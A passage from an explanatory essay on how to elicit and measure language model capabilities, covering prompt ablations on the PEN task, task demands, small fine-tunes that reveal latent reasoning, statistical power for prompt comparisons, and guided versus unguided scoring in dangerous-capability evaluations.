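Some failures do show that knowledge is missing. Firestone's example is an English speaker who has never learned Mandarin and doesn't understand a Mandarin sentence. o1-preview's zero on PEN is closer to this case than to the infants' because the model lacked the rule and the description supplied it. Success with the description shows that the model can use a rule it is given, which is worth knowing, but not that it already had the rule.

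Asking for a program in Tower of Hanoi is closer to revealing a capability than supplying one. Models that fail to list hundreds of moves correctly can reportedly write a short program that solves the puzzle. The program shows knowledge of the method that was hidden by errors in the long list.

#### Difficulties that are not part of the ability

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties that a test adds to the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish removing a demand from making a test easier. In a test of arithmetic, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas turning the sum into a story adds a demand. On PEN, a longer row makes the task itself harder, as larger numbers do in arithmetic. Having to infer an unstated rule is an extra demand if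 researchers want to measure execution, but it is the ability being tested if they want to measure rule induction.

Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four kinds of task. In one problem, the model had to find the price of a coat that costs $10 less than a chair, when the two cost $13 in total. In the higher-demand version, it had to write the answer, while in the lower-demand version, the researchers only checked whether it gave a higher probability to the right answer, $1.50, than to the tempting one, $3.

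Models generally did better when task demands were lower, and the difference was usually larger for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant for all but one of the four kinds of task, the one that includes the coat problem. Hu and Frank also tested one model on two of the tasks at ten points in its training, and found that its abilities showed up earlier on the tests with lower demands.

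The pattern was the opposite on PEN, where stating the rule raised the score of the stronger model, o1-preview, by 70 points and did not change GPT-4's. The altered arithmetic of *MatheMagic* fits Hu and Frank's pattern better, since stating the rule instead of giving eight examples raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 31 points and GPT-5's by only 10. Removing a demand can reveal an ability only if the model has it, which probably explains the difference. GPT-4o-mini could do most of the altered sums once it knew the rule, while GPT-4 could not follow PEN's rule even when the prompt stated it.

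A small gain from a more helpful prompt can therefore mean either that the model didn't need the help, as a score near 100 per cent before the change would suggest, or that it couldn't use the help, as a score near zero after the change would suggest. Hu and Frank tested models trained only to predict text and did not use chain-of-thought prompts, so their result applies to reasoning models only by analogy.

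### Counting only the attempts

Harding and Sharadin try to define capability in a way that separates ability from circumstances. Roughly, a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. In their sense, a model tries to add if adding is the best explanation of its outputs, even when some are wrong. This implies nothing about intentions. The conditions include the prompt, so researchers may look for the best prompt for each model. But they cannot use the prompt "output 57", because the model is then repeating a number and not trying to add.

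On this account, solved examples mainly affect whether a model tries the intended task, while a request to reason affects how often it succeeds when it tries. Given eight examples, o1-preview got only 5 per cent of its moves correct, so it evidently wasn't trying PEN's rule. Its answers therefore count against its ability to find the rule, but not against its ability to follow it.

Researchers could explain away almost any failure by deciding that the model wasn't trying. When o1-preview was given the description, some of its wrong answers may have come from misreading "neighbor". If four in ten of the failed answers followed a wrong rule throughout, they would make up 12 per cent of all answers. Discarding them would raise the score from 70 per cent to 70 out of 88, or about 80 per cent. Harding and Sharadin therefore want researchers to fix their test for trying in advance, and to be wary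 when the test leaves few answers to count.

Their definition also doesn't depend on who came up with the method. A model that copies the layout of a worked PEN solution is still trying to solve the new row, so its correct answers count towards the ability to solve PEN. That is reasonable for testing whether the model can carry out the procedure. Testing whether it can solve an unfamiliar task without help requires defining the task that way, for example as "solve PEN from eight examples".

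Harding and Sharadin treat prompts as part of the circumstances and the model as the function that its weights compute, but they regard this as largely a convention. When a program links many model calls in a complicated way, they would treat the whole program as a new model. The ability to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks would then belong to the voting system rather than to GPT-4.1-mini.

### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

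This example uses invented numbers to show how test results bear on whether a model can carry out PEN's rule. Suppose we initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that it can. We count a test as passed if the model solves most of the instances. A model that can't carry out the rule might still pass 1 per cent of the time, perhaps by a shortcut. A model that can carry it out passes 95 per cent of the time when given a decomposition but only 10 per cent of the time when given examples, because it then has to find the rule first.

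| Result | Chance if the model can follow the rule | Chance if it can't | Probability that it can, given the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with examples only | 10% | 1% | 91% |
| Fails with examples only | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| Passes with a decomposition | 95% | 1% | 99% |
| Fails with a decomposition | 5% | 99% | 5% |

If a model fails when given only examples, the estimated probability that it can follow the rule barely changes, because most models that can follow the rule would fail that test too. Failing with a decomposition lowers the estimate a great deal. This difference depends on the rule being hard to find from examples. If 90 per cent of the models that could follow the rule also found it from the examples, failing the examples-only test would lower the estimate to 9 per cent.

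If a model passes when given only examples, that is also evidence that it found the rule itself. Results from prompts with a description or decomposition can't provide this evidence. The evidence from examples alone is weaker for newer models, which may have seen the rule in training.

Firestone describes a case from animal research in which removing an obstacle made failure more informative. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

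GPT-4 similarly kept failing on PEN with every prompt, and even after Thomm and colleagues removed the decoys. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could not carry out the procedure in text. Its occasional successes with code don't contradict this, because the computer did the matching in those cases.

A model that fails with one decomposition might succeed with another. GPT-4 made more correct moves with one layout than with another, and in Checker Jumping, models picked suitable moves but miscopied long rows of identical letters, which a different notation might have prevented. The result in the table's last row therefore holds only if the decomposition suits the model, and researchers can't be sure of that until they have tried several.

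### Bringing out reasoning with a little training

Researchers can also try to elicit an ability by training a model a little. If this produces a large improvement, the model probably already had most of what it needed. Harding and Sharadin regard this as indirect evidence, since the trained model is, strictly speaking, a different model. They suggest that the computing power needed for the training could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

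*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that training on just 29 of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought gave the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 much of the reasoning performance that usually takes far more training. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, although they got better at predicting text like R1's. They seem to have learned R1's writing style without its reasoning ability.

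The larger model might have benefited more because training could adjust more of its parameters. To test this, the researchers froze the original weights and trained only a small add-on with 0.03 per cent as many parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially. However, even an add-on this small has many parameters. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes one for the same model, trained on 1,000 of R1's chains of thought, that has almost 10 million parameters, just under 0.03 per cent of the model's total.

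Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained a far smaller add-on of 13 numbers (26 bytes) by rewarding a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for correct answers. The model's score on school maths problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent. Larger models needed smaller updates to get most of the possible improvement.

The 15-point gain may be misleading, because the paper also quotes another team's result of 88 per cent for the same model before training. From there, the gain is less than 4 points, and much of the rest could come from differences in how the two teams prompted and scored the model. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six sets of maths problems, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40 to 50 per cent. The other team reached 55 per cent by training all 7.6 billion.

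At one byte per character, a 26-byte update could hold the text "Write the right neighbour." That is enough to state a new rule, so a small update doesn't by itself prove that the model already had the ability. But 26 bytes could not hold methods for solving six sets of maths problems, so those methods must have come mostly from the original weights. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during earlier training, in which case some of the latent ability could be memory.

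Another possible explanation for the results of the experiment with 29 chains of thought is that larger models learn new things from fewer examples, so fast learning doesn't prove that they already had the ability. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* therefore concludes only that general reasoning may be partly latent in larger models.

The same training helped one model but not another, just as the same PEN decomposition helped o1-preview but not GPT-4. The help was not enough by itself in either case, so the model that benefited must have contributed something the other lacked. Neither comparison shows whether that contribution was the whole ability or only part of it.

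### Can a prompt replace training in reasoning?

*NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) tested how far prompting can replace reasoning training. It used Qwen3 models, which can either reason at length before answering or answer directly, with the trained reasoning switched off and a set of general prompts used instead.

At each step, the model chooses two prompts from fixed lists. One directs its attention, for example to the question's wording or logical structure. The other suggests a way to proceed, such as dividing the problem up or checking an answer. The model responds to each prompt separately, combines the responses, and either continues or gives its final answer. In one example, the model has to judge which of two urns a ball came from. It works out that both urns are equally likely to yield a blue ball, so it keeps its original estimate.

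These prompts contain no solution to any particular task, unlike the decomposition of PEN, so an improvement from them is better evidence that the model already had the ability.

The main tests were seven psychological experiments, scored so that random choices get 0 and the average person gets 1. Averaged across three model sizes, scores were 0.26 when the models answered directly, 0.92 with trained reasoning and 1.55 with the structured prompts. Models given the structured prompts did especially well on estimating probabilities and learning from rewards, but did worse than models with trained reasoning on two games: choosing between slot machines whose payouts change, and deciding how far to inflate a balloon that might burst. Javadov and colleagues conclude that prompting can elicit some kinds of reasoning but is a poor substitute for training when a task involves risk and uncertainty.

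The method made between 11 and 39 calls for each decision, so it might have done well only because it used more computing power. The researchers gave two simpler methods the same number of calls. One took a majority vote among repeated answers, and the other repeatedly asked the model to reconsider its answer. Both generally did worse, although on the smallest model, repeated reconsideration did best in two of the experiments.

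The results are uneven and warrant caution. For the 32-billion-parameter model answering directly, the average of 0.01 has a standard error of 0.76, and two of the experiments consisted of a single long session. On maths and coding problems, the structured prompts roughly matched trained reasoning, but the model could also run Python code in those tests, so the prompts alone don't explain the result.

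These results are also limited as evidence that reasoning was latent before training, because both modes of a Qwen3 model use the same weights, which have already been through reasoning training. Switching the reasoning mode off doesn't undo that training, so the structured prompts may have drawn on abilities it created. A fairer test would apply the same prompts to a version of the model from before its reasoning training.

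### Claims that a model cannot do something

Elicitation matters most to people who need to know the limits of what a model might do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities, and a low score from a poor prompt could make a dangerous model look safe. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends trying many different prompts, including some that encourage the model to divide up a task. It also recommends trying tools, repeated attempts and several copies of a model working together. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to 20 times more computing power in training.

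The protocol describes elicitation as a way to "unlock or enhance" latent abilities. Unlocking an ability is different from enhancing it, but the difference often doesn't matter for AISI's purposes. If a model can help with an attack once it has a good decomposition, and an attacker can write one, the danger is the same whether the decomposition revealed the ability or supplied part of it.

Whether a prompt reveals a capability or supplies part of it also matters when an attacker lacks the expertise to write the decomposition. Thomm and colleagues could write a worked solution to PERM because they had designed the task and studied GPT-4's mistakes. A user who knew less could not have got the same result from the model. AISI therefore relates its elicitation experiments to the skills and resources of different kinds of attacker. Its protocol also warns against data leakage, which would let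 a model succeed because it has already seen test material.

A model may also fail because it runs out of tokens. In 2026, AISI gave leading models large token budgets on tasks in several fields, including cybersecurity, mathematics and healthcare. It found that testing with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what models can do, especially newer ones. Its estimates of how long a task a model can handle also rose when it increased the token limit.

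A claim that a model can't do a task should specify what help and budget the model had and what counts as success. Thomm and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro and concluded that models could not learn to combine familiar operations from a few examples in the prompt, at least on the tasks they studied. But in the same paper, o1-preview solved most instances of the PEN task when the prompt also described the rule.

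Whether this overturns the conclusion depends on how much accuracy is required. In their training experiments, Thomm and colleagues count a task as learned only when accuracy is almost perfect, and by that standard even o1-preview's 85 per cent with a decomposition is a failure. For a user who can check the answers, 85 per cent may be enough. The results support the narrower claim that o1-preview did not find PEN's rule from eight examples, but not the claim that it couldn't do PEN.

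## How should a comparison of prompts be run so that it can be interpreted?

Thomm and colleagues gave o1-preview three prompts, each of which kept everything in the one before and added something. Comparing them shows how far the score rises in total. To find out which addition raised it, researchers also need to test prompts with the combinations of additions that this series leaves out.

### Eight prompts instead of three

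A prompt for PEN can contain solved examples (E), a description (D) and worked sub-tasks (W). Including or omitting each gives eight possible prompts. The request to reason step by step should be the same in all eight, because in the o1-preview test it was added together with the description.

Each worked sub-task needs its own row. One could follow a chain through a row to its end, and another could look up the right neighbours of some listed words in a different row. If both used the same row, the prompt would contain a complete solved example, even in the conditions that are supposed to have none. A ninth prompt, with the working attached to the solved examples as in Thomm and colleagues' prompt, would allow a comparison with their results.

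The table gives invented scores for two models. Both score 0 per cent with E, 70 per cent with ED and 85 per cent with EDW, as o1-preview did.

| Ingredients in the prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 10 |
| W | 0 | 0 |
| E and D | 70 | 70 |
| E and W | 0 | 85 |
| D and W | 85 | 20 |
| E, D and W | 85 | 85 |

Suppose model A needs the task description and gains nothing from the examples, while model B needs the examples but does not need the description once the prompt also includes worked sub-tasks. Scores from the prompt ladder, which adds these parts one at a time, could not distinguish the two models.

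Which scores to subtract depends on the question being asked about an ingredient. The score with E and D minus the score with E alone shows what the description adds when the model already has examples, which is 70 points for both models. The score with D alone minus the score with no ingredients shows what the description adds on its own, which is 70 points for model A and 10 for model B. Averaging the description's effect over all four combinations of the other two ingredients gives its main effect, which is 77.5 points for A and 25 for B.

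An interaction is a difference between two such differences. Without worked sub-tasks, the interaction between description and examples is

(70 − 0) − (70 − 0) = 0 for A and (70 − 0) − (10 − 0) = 60 for B.

Calculating it takes four prompts, and the ladder contains only two of them.

The effect of one change to a prompt can depend on what else the prompt contains. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, asked GPT-4-Turbo to simplify expressions such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), and in one version told it that every intermediate result has a single digit. This hint raised accuracy from 50 to 69 per cent when the prompt included worked examples, but lowered it from 56 to 43 per cent when the prompt only asked the model to think step by step.

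The regression theory of Nguyen and colleagues gives another reason to test descriptions both with and without examples. Without examples, a precise description that may be irrelevant can help about as much as a vague one that is always relevant. After 100 examples, the precise description can still replace dozens more examples, while the vague one can replace less than half of one. A researcher who tested only without examples would conclude that the two descriptions were about equally good.

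Interactions measured in percentage points need some care when scores are near the maximum, because they have little room to rise further. Publishing all eight scores lets readers see whether this is the case.

### What else could have raised the score?

A longer prompt differs from a shorter one in more than its information. The controls in this table each remove one rival explanation.

| Control | How it would work on PEN | What it rules out |
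|---|---|---|
| False description | Tell the model to write the chain words themselves instead of their neighbours | Any confident-sounding instruction would have helped |
| Scrambled sub-tasks | Keep every worked step but shuffle the order | The vocabulary and format helped, and the order of steps did not matter |
| Irrelevant text | Add a worked solution to a sorting problem with the same number of tokens | The prompt's length changed the score |
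| Several phrasings | Write the description in five ways | One lucky or unlucky wording decided the result |
| Longer rows | Show answers of about 12 words and test answers of 50 | The model copied a pattern that fits only the sizes shown |
| New composition | Follow the chain, then write the neighbours starting from its end | The model recognised PEN from its training data |

When a prompt contains the false description, researchers should score each answer against both the true rule and the false one. On the small instance, the true rule gives "xy wv7ql xy5wv" and the false rule gives "ab ab4fq fq0zz". A model that has only the false description should return the false rule's answer and score zero on the true rule. If the prompt also contains examples, they contradict the description, and the two scores show whether the model followed the examples or the description.

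How much weight a model gives a description may depend on its training. Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks on regression problems in which one description in ten was irrelevant. The networks then gave descriptions about 88 per cent of full weight even in a test where every description was relevant, and got only 60 per cent of the possible benefit. A description can therefore produce a small gain because the model learned to discount descriptions, as well as because it cannot use the description.

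Earlier controls of this kind have shown that the reasoning in worked examples can matter little. Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo on tracking a coin through a series of flips and on joining the last letters of a list of words. It scored 98.9 per cent on the coin task and 51.1 per cent on the letter task with correct worked examples, 96.8 and 48.2 with worked examples whose reasoning was wrong, and 95.7 and 52.5 when just asked to think step by step. The content of the working therefore contributed very little. In arithmetic experiments by Zhou and colleagues, however, errors in every worked step brought Codex's accuracy almost to zero. GPT-4-Turbo may have been able to ignore bad working because the coin and letter tasks are easy to understand from the question alone.

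Phrasing matters for PEN because "neighbor" is ambiguous. Suppose a model scores between 60 and 85 per cent across five descriptions that a careful reader would consider equivalent. A 15-point gain from the worked sub-tasks would then be no larger than the effect of rewording a sentence, and an experiment with one wording could not separate the two effects.

For the new composition, the prompt keeps the same worked sub-tasks and changes the description and examples to fit the new rule. On the small instance, the answer becomes "xy5wv wv7ql xy". If the worked sub-tasks help as much as they did on PEN, the model is reusing them, but if they help only on PEN, it may be reproducing a routine for that one task.

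### Do demonstrated procedures carry over to larger instances?

Stechly and colleagues ran the best-known test of this shortly before reasoning models appeared. They used Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver moves blocks one at a time into a required arrangement. In the easiest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in order. The worked examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the test used stacks of up to 20.

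The researchers compared prompts of different generality on 261 of these stacking problems. One proof-style prompt explained what makes any plan valid. Another demonstrated an algorithm that solves any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then rebuilding the stacks. The narrowest prompt demonstrated only how to stack blocks that start on the table. The results table shows the percentage of problems solved.

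| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| Proof for any planning problem | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Algorithm for all of Blocksworld | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Algorithm for stacking only | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns and did not learn a general procedure. In their results, GPT-4 did almost as well with the general Blocksworld algorithm as with the narrowest prompt, and Claude did clearly better with the general algorithm. These results are inconsistent with their statement that only the narrowest prompt came near the full improvement.

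The fall in scores with problem size is hard to interpret, because longer solutions give more chances for slips, even to a model that has learned the procedure perfectly. Stechly and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation in their arithmetic task. Five models correctly answered all 118 sums, differences, products and quotients of two single digits that give a single digit. The models still failed on long expressions, so the researchers argue that the fault must lie in learning the algorithm, not in executing it. But solving a long expression also requires finding the innermost brackets and copying everything else unchanged, and nobody tested those operations separately. Sinha and colleagues later found that models can also make errors late in a long answer on steps they get right in isolation.

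On PEN, comparing the prompts on both short and long rows would help to distinguish poor execution from copying of the demonstrations. If scores with a description and with worked sub-tasks both fall as rows get longer, poor execution is the likely cause. If the worked sub-tasks help on short rows but not on long ones, the model probably copied the demonstrations without extending them.

Other evidence is more favourable to transfer. Codex extended its worked column addition to much longer sums than those in the prompt. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 wrote out most of the long program runs without a mistake in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. But the demonstrations were probably about as long as the test runs, so the result shows that a reasoning model can follow a long demonstrated procedure, not that it can extend a short one. The 2024 decline may not hold for current models.

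### Separating the rule from its execution

When a prompt gives only examples, the score depends on both finding the rule and following it. Researchers can separate the two by splitting the test into two runs. In the first, the model sees eight examples and writes down the rule. In the second, the same model starts fresh and receives only that written rule and a new row. It must not see the examples again, because it could then correct a bad rule or ignore it.

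The researchers also need to check whether each written rule is correct, which they can do by turning it into a program and running it on many rows, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with the explanations of altered arithmetic. Suppose the model writes 100 rules, each from a different set of examples, and 20 are correct. If runs with a correct rule solve 80 per cent of new rows, the two-stage score will be about 0.20 × 0.80 = 16 per cent, and it will be low mainly because the model seldom induces the correct rule.

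This can also be compared with the ordinary examples-only score, where the model does everything in one run. If that score is zero, the model can sometimes find the rule but fails to apply it, perhaps because the search uses most of its token budget. If the score is 40 per cent, the model must be getting some answers by a method it does not state.

The second stage could still fail because the model's rule is vague. A model might write "neighbor" and mean the right one, and a fresh run might take it to mean the left. Giving other fresh runs the researchers' own description, in the same format, shows how much of the loss comes from the wording of the model's rule. o1-preview's scores suggest that it rarely found the rule, but Thomm and colleagues never asked it to state one. This test would have measured how often it found the rule.

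### How many rows are enough?

Suppose two prompts score 70 and 85 per cent on *n* different rows each. If the prompts were really equally good, the best estimate of their common score would be the average, 0.775, and chance alone would produce differences with a standard error of

√(2 × 0.775 × 0.225 / *n*).

With 20 rows per prompt, the standard error of the difference is 0.132, so the observed difference of 0.15 is *z* = 0.15 / 0.132 ≈ 1.1 standard errors from zero. With 100 rows per prompt, the standard error is 0.059 and the same difference gives *z* ≈ 2.5. The usual threshold is 1.96, because two equally good prompts would differ by more than 1.96 standard errors only about 5 per cent of the time. A 15-point gain is therefore fairly convincing with 100 rows per prompt, but could easily be due to chance with 20.

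Planning an experiment requires a slightly different calculation, because the observed difference will vary around the true one. If the true scores are 70 and 85 per cent, the observed difference would cross the threshold about 20 per cent of the time with 20 rows per prompt, about 72 per cent with 100 rows, and about 80 per cent with 120.

Using the same rows for both prompts usually makes better use of the money. Some rows are harder than others, because their chains are longer or their decoys more tempting, and with separate sets one prompt may happen to get the easier rows. With shared rows, only those on which the prompts disagree affect the comparison. Suppose that out of 100 rows, both prompts succeed on 65, both fail on 10, only the decomposition succeeds on 20, and only the description succeeds on 5. The scores are again 85 and 70 per cent, but now

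*z* = (20 − 5) / √(20 + 5) = 3.0.

About 85 shared rows would then give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If success on a row with one prompt were independent of success with the other, *z* would be 2.5, the same as with separate rows, so pairing would not make the difference harder to detect.

A model can answer the same prompt differently from run to run, so it is worth running each row several times. However, 20 rows run five times each should not be counted as 100 rows. If the model always solves some rows and always fails others, the extra runs add no information about how it would do on new ones. The calculation should therefore use each row's average score.

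Detecting an interaction takes about twice as many rows as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because an interaction combines four scores instead of two, which doubles the variance. The number of comparisons also matters. If eight prompts were equally good and researchers tested all 28 pairs at the 5 per cent level, they would expect 1.4 false discoveries, which is a good reason to choose the main comparisons before looking at the scores.

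### Reporting scores with and without help

Some evaluators already publish assisted and unassisted scores side by side. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 40 tasks from computer security competitions, where the solver must find a hidden string. In the unguided mode, the model gets only the goal. In the other mode, it answers a series of questions that lead up to the goal, such as which file contains the account credentials. The questions reveal much of the plan, though not the answers.

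The researchers report three percentages: complete tasks solved without guidance, final questions answered correctly with guidance, and the average share of all questions answered correctly.

| Model | Unguided | Guided, final question | Guided, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5 | 15.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 17.5 | 28.7 |
| o1-preview | 10.0 | 10.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5 | 15.0 | 20.5 |

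o1-preview answered the largest share of the questions, yet guidance did not increase the number of tasks it completed. A single "guided score" would have hidden one of these facts. With 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 points, so Claude's apparent loss from guidance is one task and Llama's gain is three.

The modes differed in their action limits as well as in guidance. An unguided model could take 15 actions in total, while a guided one could take five per question, or 25 on a task with five questions. Zhang and colleagues also had to raise o1-preview's output limit from 2,000 tokens to 32,768, because it often returned an empty response at the lower limit. For a comparison on PEN, the limits should be the same for every prompt and high enough that they cause few runs to fail under any of them.

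Google DeepMind has tried to measure help to a model on a continuous scale. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, one of its researchers describes several ways to do this when a model fails a whole task. Evaluators can break the task into smaller parts, or a person can choose the best of several next steps that the model suggests. They then express the help in bits. Choosing one of eight equally likely options supplies three bits (2<sup>3</sup> = 8).

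On a PEN row of 62 words, telling the model one correct word supplies about six bits, and dictating a 14-word answer supplies about 83. A model that needs two corrections has received 12 bits, so it found most of the answer itself. The number of bits could fall from one model to the next even if both still failed without help. But the number also depends on how evaluators count. The DeepMind method adds one bit even when the person accepts the model's first suggestion, so a long series of trivial steps can appear to need as much help as one hard step.

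When a task is tested in parts, the model may start a part from a prepared state that differs from any it would reach by itself. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), the DeepMind team split one task, implementing a research paper, into four milestones and started ten runs from a prepared state at each. Two Gemini models failed every run, and the team put the chance of completing the whole task below one in 2,700. On PEN, researchers could ask for the chain alone, then supply a correct chain and ask for the neighbours. If the model scored 90 and 95 per cent on these parts, multiplying the scores would give an expected score of about 86 per cent on the whole task. An actual score of 70 per cent would mean that the model loses accuracy when combining the parts, or that a neat list of chain words from the researchers is easier to use than its own working.

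### What to publish, and what developers advise

A report should include the full text of every prompt, including the examples, their order and the required answer format, so that readers can interpret or repeat the comparison. It should also give the exact model version, the test date, the number of rows and runs, and the score and partial scores for each prompt. Dropping unfinished runs can reverse the result, so the report should state the time and token limits and how many runs reached them under each prompt. According to *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's interface marks a response that hits the token limit with a specific stop reason, which makes these runs easy to count.

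The reasoning setting also belongs on the list. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can choose among several levels of reasoning effort but cannot switch reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra. They also cannot set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, while the model is reasoning. Researchers therefore cannot remove the randomness from these models' outputs and have to average over repeated runs.

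OpenAI advised against prescribing steps to its o-series reasoning models, and developers still mostly give this advice. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired outcome and avoiding step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. Anthropic writes that a general request to think thoroughly often works better than a plan written by hand, because Claude's reasoning frequently goes beyond what a person would prescribe.

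Anthropic makes two exceptions that bear on PEN. It recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters, and it still recommends worked examples that show a problem, the method and the answer. Such examples are close to a decomposition prompt. Anthropic also considers separate calls useful when developers need to inspect intermediate results.

The companies support this advice with little published data. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80 per cent of the standing instructions in its coding tool, Claude Code, for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is a large prompt ablation, but on work that the models already knew how to do. In a PEN-like task with an invented rule, the exact path matters and the model has no earlier practice to draw on. Based on the advice, we would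 expect worked sub-tasks to add little once the prompt contains a clear description. The crossed design tests this directly by comparing the prompts with and without W when D is present.
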